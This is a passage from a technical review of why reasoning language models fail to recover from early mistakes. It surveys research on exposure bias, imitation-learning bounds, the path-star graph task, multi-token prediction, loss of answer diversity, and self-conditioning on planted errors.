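Exposure bias might make the repair probability low because the model has had no practice at correcting its own mistakes, whereas the compounding formula assumes the probability is zero. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, also imply a probability close to zero. They argue that fine-tuning treats every earlier step as correct, so "the model never learns to recover from failure".

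Chen and colleagues examined 484 wrong answers to mathematics problems from four models and found that 89 percent contained an early error that the later reasoning never recovered from. Because they counted only wrong answers, this figure does not show that models are unable to recover from their mistakes. If a model made an early error in ten solutions and repaired nine of them, those nine would end in correct answers and be left out of the count.

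The strong claim also faces a conceptual objection. Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, points out that training on correct prefixes follows from the chain rule, because fitting the probability of a text one token at a time requires conditioning on the tokens that are actually in it. Schmidt therefore treats exposure bias as a failure of generalization. Almost every long prefix is new to the model, including the correct ones, and models routinely cope with new prefixes. So the strong claim needs evidence that what a model learned from other prefixes doesn't carry over to one containing "9 − 7 = 2", in addition to evidence that the model never saw that error in training.

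### Do errors grow in practice?

*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) frames the problem as imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert from recorded examples. Teacher forcing is then behaviour cloning, the simplest such method. If the learner's average error on the expert's prefixes is ε per token, its total error over T tokens of its own writing lies between Tε and T²ε. The lower bound, Tε, applies when errors don't affect later tokens. The upper bound, T²ε, applies when a single error can make every later token wrong, since an error can occur at any of T positions and affect up to T tokens. For ε = 0.001 and T = 200, the range is from 0.2 to 40.

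They then had GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, continue Wikipedia passages up to a length of 512 tokens, and used a second GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia as a stand-in for the expert. Total error grew almost as fast as T². Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts real text, correlated almost perfectly with the error on correct prefixes but only weakly with the error on prefixes the model had generated itself, so a developer who watches only the training loss could miss the problem.

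But error accumulation depended heavily on how the software picked each token. Errors exceeded the no-accumulation level by 61 percent when it always took the most probable token, by 39 percent with ordinary sampling and by 25 percent with more random sampling. The trained model was the same in all three cases, so teacher forcing can't be the only cause. The stand-in expert is also a weak point, because it too learned by teacher forcing and its probabilities on strange text may be no more trustworthy than those of the model it is used to evaluate.

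An earlier paper, *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), found almost no sign of exposure bias. The researchers trained a transformer on Wikipedia and had it continue either real text or text it had generated. If exposure bias were serious, the continuations of real text should have been much better, and the gap should have grown with longer prefixes. But the two differed by less than 1 percent on five automatic scores, and the gap did not clearly grow as prefixes lengthened from 20 to 60 tokens. The model even produced fairly good text after prefixes with shuffled words.

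These results conflict less than they appear to, because He and colleagues looked at short stretches of sampled text, while Arora and colleagues found the largest effects in long stretches of the most probable text. We can't learn much about reasoning from either experiment, because returning to fluent prose after a garbled prefix is much easier than noticing that 9 − 7 was a bad start. In one of He and colleagues' samples, the model continued an air force officer's biography with a fluent but surely false sentence saying that he flew Mitsubishi Zero fighters "in large numbers" after the war.

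### When the model can match the expert

The T² bound made many researchers think that behaviour cloning was bound to do badly on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that with the logarithmic loss, the one that language models use, this need not happen. In the simplest case, where the expert always writes the same next token after a given prefix, the learner's shortfall in reward is at most

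8R × log(2N / δ) / n,

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here R is the largest total reward a trace can earn, N is the number of candidate models that training chooses among, and n is the number of example traces. The length of a trace does not appear. With R = 1, a million candidates, δ = 0.01 and 10,000 traces, the shortfall is at most 0.015, for traces of 100 tokens or 100,000.

The key step in the proof is to consider the first token where the learner and the expert disagree. Until then, both have written the same prefix, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same on the expert's prefixes, which are used in training, as on the learner's own. If training makes that chance small, it is also small when the learner generates text itself.

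This is also why the error rate shouldn't be held at 1 percent as the trace gets longer. Longer example traces contain more tokens to learn from, so the error rate per token can fall. If the chance of ever disagreeing during a trace stays at 10 percent, the error rate per token is about 0.05 percent for 200 tokens and 0.005 percent for 2,000.

The result depends on three conditions. The model must be able to represent the expert's behaviour, the total reward must not grow with the length of the trace, and longer traces must not require a more complicated model. The second condition holds when the reward is for a correct final answer. Transformers help with the third because they use the same weights at every position. If the expert chooses at random among several continuations, as a sampled language model does, the shortfall shrinks more slowly as the number of traces grows, but it still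 doesn't depend on their length.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and performance was no worse in 500-step episodes than in 50-step ones. Performance did get worse with length on the one language-like task, in which a small transformer had to close a string of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task itself, since longer strings need a more complicated expert. Mathematical reasoning probably resembles the bracket task more than the robot task in this respect, because problems that need longer solutions are usually harder.

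More importantly, the proof for the simple case does not rely on recovery. It assumes that the learner may lose the entire reward as soon as it first disagrees with the expert, and shows that such a disagreement is rare. A model could therefore meet the guarantee and still never recover from a mistake. Foster and colleagues' result answers the compounding argument well, but it does little to address the claim that models lack practice at recovering.

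Foster and colleagues give an example, which they call somewhat contrived, where practice works better than only watching an expert. In a two-step task, the expert's first move follows a very complicated pattern, but any wrong first move is easy to correct at the second step. A learner that only watches the expert needs more examples as the pattern gets more complicated, while one that makes its own first moves and sees what the expert would do next needs only a few. The example shows that learning to repair an error can take far fewer examples than learning to avoid it. This could matter where training teaches the first decision of a solution badly.

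### When the model cannot match the expert

Rohatgi and colleagues study the case where no candidate model can reproduce the expert exactly. They use the squared Hellinger distance to compare a model's distribution over whole texts with the expert's. It is zero when the two are identical. If the best candidate is at distance ε², next-token training can produce one at a distance of about ε² × H, where H is the length of the text in tokens. With ε² = 0.0001, that distance is about 0.01 for 100 tokens, but for 10,000 tokens the two distributions may have little in common.

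A model can have a lower training loss than another and still depart from the expert far more often, as an invented example shows. Suppose traces have 1,000 tokens and the expert always has one right continuation. Candidate A copies the expert perfectly on 999 problems in 1,000, but on the last it gives each right token a probability of only 0.0067, a loss of 5 per token. Its average loss per trace is 0.001 × 1,000 × 5 = 5. Candidate B gives every right token a probability of 0.996, a loss of 0.004 per token, so its average loss per trace is 1,000 × 0.004 = 4. Training selects B, even though B completes a trace without departing from the expert only 0.996¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent for A.

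Rohatgi and colleagues name the distillation of a powerful teacher into a weaker student as a likely case of this kind, which would include the distilled Qwen models in the lock-in tests. Their results concern the worst case, however. The proof that no next-token objective can avoid growth with length uses an exponentially small mismatch and models that, unlike transformers, have separate parameters for every position. They also describe a training method that avoids the growth altogether, but it requires too much computation to be practical.

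### Correct text often contains mistakes

The prefixes in teacher forcing are "correct" only in the sense that they come from the training text, which can itself be full of errors. On a web forum, one person may post a faulty proof and another may point out the flaw, and a model that learns to predict the thread gets practice moving from a mistake to its correction. Reasoning traces give even more practice, because teacher models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out failed approaches and then abandon them.

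This shows that models do see recoveries in training, but they rarely see recoveries from the mistakes they themselves make. A small student model may confuse two formulas that R1 never confuses, and then none of R1's retractions will show it how to correct that mistake. Published solutions usually leave out failed attempts, and plenty of text contains errors that nobody corrects, from which a model may learn to continue without correcting its own. The distilled Qwen models were trained on R1's retractions and still recovered badly in the lock-in tests, so examples of recovery by a stronger model do not remove the problem.

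### Learning from the student's own traces

If the problem is that student models are trained on prefixes they didn't generate, the obvious remedy is on-policy distillation, in which the student generates the prefixes and the teacher scores each token. Suppose the student generated "7" after "9 −" with probability 0.3, and the teacher gives it a probability of 0.03. The token's advantage is log(0.03 / 0.3) ≈ −2.3, so training makes it less likely. Each token gets its own advantage, unlike in basic GRPO, where all the tokens in a response share one.

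This method also has a drawback, which Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) call reversed exposure bias in *Backtracking When It Strays*. A student's flawed trace is as unfamiliar to the teacher as the teacher's good trace is to the student. The researchers found that the teacher consistently gave the student's tokens lower probabilities than the student did, so its feedback mostly discouraged those tokens and gave little guidance on what to generate instead.

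*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measures the drawback. When a 4-billion-parameter teacher continued from the partial traces of a 0.6-billion-parameter student, its accuracy fell quickly towards the student's as the prefix grew. Some fall is inevitable, as in the lock-in tests, so the training results are better evidence. Supervising only the first 30 percent of each trace worked as well as supervising all of it, while supervising only the last 30 percent taught the student almost nothing. If on-policy distillation worked mainly by giving practice in repair, the later part should be valuable, because that is where the student has mistakes to repair. The result fits better with the idea that students learn to start their reasoning well, although the student's earlier mistakes may also leave the teacher unable to demonstrate a repair that late in the trace.

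Wang and colleagues also tried to measure exposure bias directly. They compared a student's next-token probabilities on its own traces with its probabilities on the teacher's traces, and found that the two diverged more as the traces got longer. They take this as evidence that errors accumulate. But these are predictions on two different texts. If one trace has reached "9 − 5 =" and another "4 × 7 =", a perfect model will predict 4 in the first and 28 in the second, and the divergence will be very large. Two good solutions to the same problem diverge in the same way, so the measure doesn't show that the student made more errors on its own traces or failed to recover from them. Comparing two independent traces by the same teacher would show how much divergence to expect without any errors.

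Their training method, MOTAB, is a better test. It builds its examples as follows.

1. The student writes a solution step by step, and the teacher computes how probable it finds each step. The method tolerates less probable steps where the teacher is itself uncertain, since several continuations may be good there.
2. When a step falls below the threshold, the method looks back for the step at which the probability dropped most sharply, and the teacher writes a new continuation from just before it.
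3. The training example consists of the student's trace, including the stray steps, then a word such as "However", then the teacher's continuation.

In the Countdown problem, the student might write 9 − 7 = 2, then 4 × 5 = 20, then 20 + 2 + 2 = 24. The teacher assigns the last step a very low probability. If the sharpest drop came at 9 − 7, the teacher starts again from the original numbers. The finished example contains the student's three steps, then "However", then 9 − 5 = 4, 4 × 7 = 28 and 28 − 4 = 24. Unlike scheduled sampling, this gives the student a target that makes sense after its mistake.

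Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of about 3 percent. The lead over the best competing method in their main comparison was 7 points with Qwen3-32B as the teacher and 2.5 points with gpt-oss-120b. In a separate comparison with smaller models, MOTAB did about as well as on-policy distillation, at a lower cost in computing. The versions with parts removed are the most informative for the question of repair. All of these results are for a 4-billion-parameter student of Qwen3-32B:

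| Training examples | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's traces only | 21.25 | 24.17 |
| MOTAB without looking back for the source of the error | 30.83 | 27.91 |
| MOTAB without the stray steps | 32.08 | 29.58 |
| Full MOTAB | 34.17 | 31.67 |

In the version without the stray steps, each example leaves out the student's mistake and joins its good steps to the teacher's continuation. Training on these examples still gives most of the improvement over training on the teacher's traces alone. Including the mistakes and their corrections adds another 2 points on each test, which is five more correct attempts out of 240 (30 problems with eight attempts each). So examples that begin with the student's own steps clearly help, but the evidence that including its corrected mistakes helps further is weak.

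### What exposure bias predicts

If models recover badly because they lack practice, they should do so after any kind of mistake that is rare in their training text, whether or not making the mistake once makes them more likely to repeat it. Researchers can test this by inserting different kinds of error into a trace. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) does this with 13 models of 7 to 405 billion parameters, using wrong arithmetic, missing steps, superfluous steps, faulty unit conversions and false statements attributed to experts. Such a test would also need an estimate of how common each kind of error is in the training text to bear on exposure bias. The *TopoBench* results fit the prediction loosely, since a rare error (forgetting a rule) did more harm than a common one (repetition), but forgetting a rule is a worse mistake regardless of how rare it is.

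Exposure bias also predicts that training on a model's own prefixes will improve its recovery from mistakes beyond any general gain in accuracy. MOTAB's scores can't distinguish better recovery from better overall accuracy, because every attempt starts from scratch. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) tests recovery more directly. It uses reinforcement learning to train a model that starts from the openings of failed attempts. To test recovery, the researchers took 131 questions that every model in the comparison sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, cut a wrong attempt by each model at every tenth of its length, and generated 32 continuations from each cut. They describe the trained model as better able to recover from early mistakes.

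Ordinary RLVR also trains a model on its own prefixes, so by this reasoning QwQ-32B should have done better than the distilled models in the lock-in tests, but it did not. The models differ in other ways, perhaps including how much their openings vary. Even so, lack of practice alone doesn't easily explain why QwQ-32B is still so easily trapped after this training.

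## Why does next-token training teach the first decision badly?

In many worked solutions, the opening step is hard to choose and the later steps follow easily from it. A model can then remove most of its next-token loss by learning the easy steps, which leaves only a weak training signal for the opening. On some artificial graph problems, models never learn to choose the opening step better than at random. This failure depends on details of the task, and models can largely avoid it by writing out a search before they choose. A milder problem probably affects reasoning models. When solutions show which approach the solver took but not why, a model can become confident in its choice of approach for poor reasons, and repeated attempts then tend to open the same way.

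### A choice between two arms

Bachmann and Nagarajan isolated the effect with the path-star task. Several arms lead away from a start node, and the model must write the path to a goal at the end of one of them. Here is a small example, with start 3 and goal 6:

```
      8 → 1 → 6   (goal)
    ↗
  3
    ↘
      5 → 9 → 2
```

The prompt lists the edges in random order (9–2, 3–8, 1–6, 5–9, 8–1, 3–5), then the start and the goal. The right answer is 3, 8, 1, 6. Every problem has new node numbers, so the model needs a general method.

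An easy method is to work backwards. The edge into 6 comes from 1, the edge into 1 comes from 8, and the edge into 8 comes from 3. But the model has to do this internally before it writes the 8. Under teacher forcing, the other nodes need much less:

| Node to predict | Path shown to the model | What it must work out |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | Which neighbour of 3 leads to 6 |
| 1 | 3, 8 | Which edge starts at 8 |
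| 6 | 3, 8, 1 | Which edge starts at 1 |

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the simple lookup in the last two rows the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. If the model starts by guessing among 100 possible node numbers, its loss on these three nodes is 3 × log 100 = 13.8. Once it can look up edges and guesses only between 8 and 5, the loss is log 2 = 0.69. Learning the lookup therefore removes 95 percent of the loss without teaching the model anything about planning.

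The remaining 0.69 is hard to reduce because getting only some of the steps right doesn't lower the loss. To predict the 8 better than chance, the model must chain several backward lookups, and one wrong lookup leads to an arbitrary node. With ten candidate operations for each of four steps, there would be 10⁴ = 10,000 possible chains, only one of which lowers the loss. The model could have learned the steps one at a time from the middle nodes of the path, but the shortcut has already brought their loss to almost zero. Bachmann and Nagarajan show that, under assumptions like these, the time needed to find the right chain grows exponentially with its length.

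### A failure to learn

The model makes the first choice at chance, even on problems drawn from the same distribution as its training data. When it picks the wrong arm, it follows that arm without error. The model therefore failed to learn the first choice, rather than accumulating small errors as it generates its answer.

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested this on a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, a language model with a different architecture, using 200,000 training graphs of each shape. The models fitted the training data perfectly, yet on new graphs with d arms their accuracy was about 1/d. When given a random neighbour of the start node, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. We would expect this if they had learned only to look up edges.

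Having the model write the path backward, from goal to start, made the task easy even for models trained from scratch. These models could therefore learn the backward method when each of its steps had its own target.

Bachmann and Nagarajan correctly say that no program wrapped around such a model could extract a plan from it, but a program that checked where each path ended could still find the answer by sampling repeatedly. With two arms, ten independent guesses would include the right one 99.9 percent of the time. The model's pass@k is therefore excellent despite its poor pass@1, provided that it keeps guessing evenly.

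### Predicting several tokens at once

If later nodes are too easy to predict when the model sees the path so far, one remedy is to hide that path. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the answer in the input with identical placeholder tokens, so the model had to predict every node from the graph alone. Most models trained this way could not even fit the training data, but on some of the easier graphs, models learned to solve new problems. In the case plotted in their paper, accuracy rose earlier in training for nodes near the goal, which suggests that the model was learning to work backwards.

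Multi-token prediction is a less drastic version. The model still sees the correct prefix, but separate output layers predict the next k tokens from it. With k = 2, the loss at each position is

−½ [log P₁(next token) + log P₂(token after next)].

In the example, the model must now predict both 8 and 1 after seeing only the 3. The 1 is easier to learn because it is a single lookup back from the goal. Learning it gives the model part of the chain that leads to the 8. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a simplified two-layer transformer and three-node paths. The extra prediction trains the first layer to find the goal, and the second layer can then find the node before it. With next-token prediction, the two layers must learn their parts together from one entangled training signal.

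Huang and colleagues found that next-token models stayed at 50 percent accuracy on a two-armed graph with five-node paths, while models with k = 2 reached 100 percent with half a million examples. They also tried binary trees, where the path forks at every node and the edge lookup no longer works. Next-token models learned these trees given more data or parameters, but multi-token models usually did better, so removing the shortcut is not the only benefit of multi-token prediction. On Countdown, accuracy rose modestly, from 60.3 to 64.9 percent with seven-token prediction. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that requires finding true-or-false values that satisfy many conditions, it rose from 10.4 to 87.5 percent.

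Multi-token prediction has limits too. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), a multi-token model with four output layers failed on a graph with five arms of length five, whereas a model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved it. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that training a model to predict its own next internal state succeeded on every graph tested, while multi-token prediction again fell short. According to *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), even models that generate tokens out of order learned the task in some training runs but stagnated in others.

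In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) kept next-token prediction but changed the training data. In some examples, they inserted a copy of a later piece of the path before the first decision. Models trained on this mixture solved graphs with 2, 5 and 20 arms of length five, on which ordinary models scored 50, 20 and 5 percent. On graphs with two arms of length ten, the models trained on the mixture stayed near 50 percent when they answered directly, but reached 91 percent when they first wrote a piece of the later path.

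### What makes the task hard?

The shortcut is only part of the explanation. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) trained small models to predict only the first node, so there were no later nodes to look up, and the models still failed. The shortcut therefore does not directly interfere with learning the first node. At most, it uses up supervision that might have helped, which does not explain why the goal alone teaches the model so little.

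Shuffling the edges makes the task much harder. When Frydenlund kept each arm's edges together and put the question before the graph, the models learned the task in every run, with two to five arms. When the edges were shuffled again, every run failed. The success with intact arms somewhat overstates the models' ability, because they can find the first node by counting back a fixed number of positions from the goal. Overfitting also contributed to the failures, since almost every training graph appeared with only one goal and the models could memorise accidental links between nodes and answers. When the same graph was shown with several goals, a model that reads the whole prompt in both directions before answering learned the original task in up to 5 of 11 runs, still with teacher forcing.

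*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) later showed that ordinary left-to-right models can learn it too, at least on small graphs. Several changes worked: hiding some of the answer nodes in the input, asking for a node partway along an arm instead of the end, or mixing arms of different lengths. The last two leave the shortcut available but give the model shorter backward searches that it can build up into the long one. Frydenlund also asked models to pair the first node of each arm with its last. They could name a first node but not the last node of the same arm, even though this requires no choice between arms. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is following several edges internally rather than planning, and warns against treating graph search as a stand-in for search in general.

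Nagarajan's later work also narrows the original claim. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had models memorise the edges of one very large graph instead of reading a new graph in each prompt. The models then chose the first node with up to 100 percent accuracy on paths they had never seen, even when path training used only the loss on that node. They had learned similar representations for nodes on the same arm, so one comparison could replace the chain of lookups. A reasoning model that knows a branch of mathematics well might likewise recognise a promising approach without searching for it, though the evidence so far comes from artificial graphs.

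In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested how many steps a model can chain before it writes anything. They trained models on the first node alone, using arms of a single length each time. A tiny transformer managed three steps, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five. GPT-5.4 managed seven with a few examples in its prompt and its reasoning mode off. These figures are generous because they count any accuracy detectably above chance as success. The shortest arms on which Bachmann and Nagarajan's models failed have four nodes after the start, and the tiny transformer also fails at four, so the two results largely agree.

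Scale therefore helps only a little when the model must choose immediately. But Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the path backwards from the goal before answering, and these models solved twenty-step graphs after only 20 training updates. A model can do the same in a reasoning trace if its training has taught it to search before it commits.

### Solutions that hide the reason for a choice

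Published solutions rarely include that search. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) argue that training examples often contain "forks in the road", where several continuations look possible and the text does not show why the solver chose one. They propose that a model trained on such examples learns to choose by irrelevant cues, becomes confident in them and stops generating the alternatives.

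To test this, Nguyen and colleagues turned the path-star graph into arithmetic. For example, if a = 5, b = a + 2, c = b + 4, d = a + 3, and e = d + 1, what is c? The forward solution starts at a and computes b = 7, then c = 11. Its first step requires a choice, because both b and d can be computed from a. The reversed solution starts from the question and substitutes, giving c = b + 4 = a + 6 = 11. This requires no choice, because each variable has only one definition. They fine-tuned models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on 6,400 larger problems, each with two branches of length ten, for 16 passes through the data.

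With reversed solutions, both models quickly reached near-perfect pass@k for every k and stayed there. With forward solutions, pass@1 rose steadily, but pass@k for larger k rose and then fell, with bigger drops at larger k. The models also became more confident at the fork, and by the end they gave high probability to their chosen branch whether it was right or wrong.

A made-up example shows how confidence can have this effect. Suppose a model at first picks each branch with probability 0.5 and makes no mistakes after the fork. Its pass@1 is 0.50 and its pass@8 is 1 − 0.5⁸ = 0.996. After more training, it picks the right branch with probability 0.99 on 70 percent of problems and 0.01 on the rest. Its pass@1 rises to 0.70, but its pass@8 drops to 0.72 because all eight attempts nearly always take the wrong branch on the remaining problems.

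Memorisation would explain the timing. A model that guesses at the fork incurs a loss of 0.69 on every training problem, and after many passes it can avoid this by memorising the correct branch for each one. On a new problem, the memorised cues still make the model confident, but they no longer lead it to the right branch. Consistent with this, Nguyen and colleagues found that just reordering the definitions in a prompt could make a model switch branches.

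The reversed solutions differ from the forward ones in more than the fork, so Nguyen and colleagues added a control. They kept the forward order but began with a short rationale, such as "since s depends on p, l, m … and o, I choose branch o". With this change, pass@k no longer fell. The smaller model's pass@1 rose from 0.74 after one pass to 0.93 after sixteen, and its pass@32 rose from 0.99 to 1.00. This rules out the direction of the calculation as the cause. But the model may have lacked more than a reason for its choice. The rationale writes out the backward search by listing the variables on the path from the goal to the fork, so it gives the model room to compute the choice as well as explain it.

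Nguyen and colleagues also tested RLVR by fine-tuning models for one pass on forward or reversed solutions and then training them with GRPO. Pass@k at large k again declined only with forward solutions, so whether reinforcement learning narrowed the models' choices depended on the data, at least on this task. GRPO may still contribute by turning a slight preference at a fork into a strong one.

### Two methods for each problem

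The graph task has one right branch, whereas in ordinary mathematics several approaches may work. Nguyen and colleagues studied problems with several approaches using GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, with solutions in natural language and in Python code. Both versions of the training data contained equal numbers of each kind of solution. Each problem came with only one kind in the first version and with both in the second.

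When models trained on one method per problem, pass@1 kept rising while pass@k at large k rose and then fell sharply. Pass@k stayed nearly stable when they trained on both methods per problem. Models trained on one method per problem came to answer some test questions almost always in code and others almost always in words, while models trained on both kept mixing the two. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo model showed the same pattern.

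Two solutions to a problem are harder to memorise than one, but training on more solutions does little unless they differ. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model write five solutions to each of a set of programming problems, showing it the earlier ones each time and asking for something different. They then fine-tuned the model on all five as if it had written each one independently, without checking whether any were correct. Pass@100 rose by 10.8 to 12.5 points on three test sets. When they instead trained on five solutions that the model had written independently, pass@100 changed by between −3.4 and +1.8 points.

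The gain came with a drop in pass@1 of about 2 points on two test sets and 6 points on the third. A developer who reports only single-attempt accuracy would have no reason to accept that tradeoff.

### The opening word

Nguyen and colleagues found that the first word of a trace can change how a trained reasoning model proceeds. They made DeepSeek's distilled models begin their traces with different words, such as "Okay", "Let" or "To". Openings like "Okay" led to long traces with more checking and revising, and to better scores on mathematics tests. Asked for 66 + 50 in base 7, the 8-billion-parameter model opened with "First" and answered 116. When made to open with "Okay", it checked its work and reached the correct answer, 146.

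More checking did not always help. Asked for the capital of Greece, the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered Athens when its response opened with "The". When it opened with "Okay", the model produced Athens, went back and forth for several paragraphs, and settled on Thessaloniki. Without intervention, the models tended to reason too little about arithmetic in unusual bases and too much about capitals. The opening word may also continue to affect the trace after the first few tokens. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) tests this by changing only the first word and keeping the next 50 to 200 tokens fixed, and describes the word's effect on trace length as persistent.

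A model may still be able to produce alternatives it no longer samples. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on small models fine-tuned on mathematics. They chose the opening word at random from the eight most probable and let the model continue normally, which recovered part of the lost pass@k. They argue that this works better than adding randomness throughout, but their results support that much less at the end of training than early on. After eight training passes, the 0.5-billion-parameter model's pass@8 was 0.73 with varied openings and 0.72 with a higher sampling temperature, which makes every token choice more random.

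### From toy graphs to reasoning models

The path-star results alone are weak evidence about large reasoning models. The task removes most of what might help a model choose, because its nodes have no meaning, its edges are in random order, and each model usually trains on arms of one length. Real training text contains both easy and hard problems, so a model can learn short searches first. This kind of help made Frydenlund's models succeed. Reasoning models can also write out a search before they choose.

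Nguyen and colleagues' argument requires less. It assumes only that solutions often omit the reason for an approach, as they plainly do in most textbooks, and that models train on them long enough to pick up irrelevant cues. The experiment with words and code shows the effect on ordinary, if easy, mathematics. However, their models were small and trained on narrow sets of examples for up to 16 passes. Larger and more varied data should make memorisation harder. Traces from models such as DeepSeek-R1 also include abandoned approaches, which supply some of the missing reasons. It is unclear how much of the effect remains at the scale of current models.

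### Revising a confident choice

A model that always opens the same way can still change course later. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish this ability to recover within one attempt from the question they study, which is why independent attempts resemble each other. Their experiment with opening words shows the difference, because a model that reliably starts with "Okay" has settled on a style of reasoning in which it revises more.

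In the path-star task, a wrong first choice is hard to avoid but easy to notice, because the path ends at 2 instead of 6. The model could then return to 3 and take the other arm. This resembles the two-step example from imitation learning theory, where learning to repair a mistake took far fewer examples than learning to avoid it. But the forward solutions in these experiments always go straight to the goal, so they contain no examples of turning back.

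The hypothetical model from earlier confidently picks the wrong branch on 30 percent of problems. If it noticed the error and switched branches in nine out of ten of those cases, its pass@1 would rise from 0.70 to 0.97 without any change in its first choices. A model that still chose evenly between the branches but never switched would remain at 0.50.

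## Why do models stay consistent with what they have already written?

Language models learn to continue a text the way it began, and a text that contains one error often contains more later. When researchers put wrong answers in a model's context, the model usually becomes less accurate, and its new mistakes tend to resemble the ones they planted. This consistency pressure probably contributes to path lock-in. However, most of the experiments put the errors in the prompt or in earlier replies, not in the trace the model is writing. In the most direct test, removing the bad part of a trace and restarting made success more likely, but more than four in five restarts still failed.

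### An error as evidence about the author

Suppose that careful authors wrote 90 percent of the worked solutions in a training set and make an error in 2 percent of their steps. Careless authors wrote the rest and make an error in 30 percent. A good predictor that has seen nothing yet should expect an error in the first step with probability

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.048.

If the first step does contain an error, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the author is careless as

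0.1 × 0.30 / 0.048 = 0.625,

and the chance of an error in the next step rises to 0.375 × 0.02 + 0.625 × 0.30 = 0.195. Continuing in the same way gives these values:

| Text so far | Chance that the author is careless | Chance of an error in the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 4.8% |
| One error | 62.5% | 19.5% |
| Two errors | 96% | 28.9% |
| One error, then ten correct steps | 5% | 3.5% |

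This applies even if the model doesn't contain anything like a list of authors. Training lowers the next-token loss, and a model gets a low loss on such a mixture of texts by making roughly the same predictions as this calculation. Researchers have used a Bayesian account of this kind to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites that account to explain why wrong solutions in a prompt mislead models.

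An error in a text suggests a careless author. This inference is sound when somebody else wrote the text, but misleading when the model did, because the error may come from an unlucky draw during sampling. After such a draw, the model switches from predicting like a mostly careful author to predicting like a mostly careless one, even though its weights and the knowledge stored in them haven't changed.

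A model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has written also depends on what follows errors in the training text. If many authors make mistakes and then correct them, an error is evidence that a correction is coming. Traces by models such as DeepSeek-R1 contain many such corrections, so training on them could weaken this tendency or even reverse it.

### How this differs from exposure bias

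Exposure bias should cause errors when a prefix is unfamiliar, and those errors could be of any kind. Consistency pressure should cause errors even after a mistake the model saw often in training, if the texts containing that mistake usually continued without correcting it. It should also make later errors resemble earlier ones. An author who has confused two formulas once will probably confuse them again, and a model that predicts such authors well will do the same. Larger models should still be affected, since they are better at working out what kind of text they are continuing.

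Zhang, Press and colleagues observed a similar effect before reasoning models existed. For *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), they tested chatbots on questions to which the chatbots often gave an immediate wrong answer and then tried to justify it. For example, after wrongly denying that a number was prime, a chatbot might offer a false factorisation. When asked about such claims separately, the chatbots often recognised them as false. Ignorance therefore can't explain all of these mistakes. A natural alternative is that the first answer led the chatbots to make false claims that supported it.

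### Planted errors in a running total

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a much simpler task, keeping a running total. The prompt gives a number for each of 100 words, such as 88 for "alarm" and −31 for "coach". On each turn the model receives one word and must reply with the new total, so "alarm" followed by "coach" should produce 88 and then 57. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but their accuracy fell as the conversation went on.

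In this experiment, an early mistake does not by itself make later replies wrong, because the researchers counted a reply as correct if it added the new number properly to the previous total, even when that total was wrong. The fall in accuracy could still have come from the length of the conversation alone, rather than from the model's earlier errors. To separate the two explanations, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100.

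Both explanations were partly right. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start. The more errors the history contained, the worse they did, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Models of more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfect after 100 turns of error-free history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

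Under this scoring, a model that noticed the mistakes and restored the true total would be marked wrong, because its reply would no longer follow from the previous one. This penalty is unlikely to explain the result, since the models answered without written working, and even the largest could not reliably add more than about six numbers at once that way.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning is in-context learning applied to the model's own mistakes, but they did not test this directly. Their evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. They read descriptions of failed runs by AI agents on three benchmarks and judged that 20, 33 and 48 percent of the failures resembled self-conditioning, often because the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. But an agent might also repeat a mistake because it can't find a better approach.

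### Does a reasoning trace protect the model?

Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which write a trace before each reply, did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same regardless of how many errors the history contained, even when every earlier reply was wrong.

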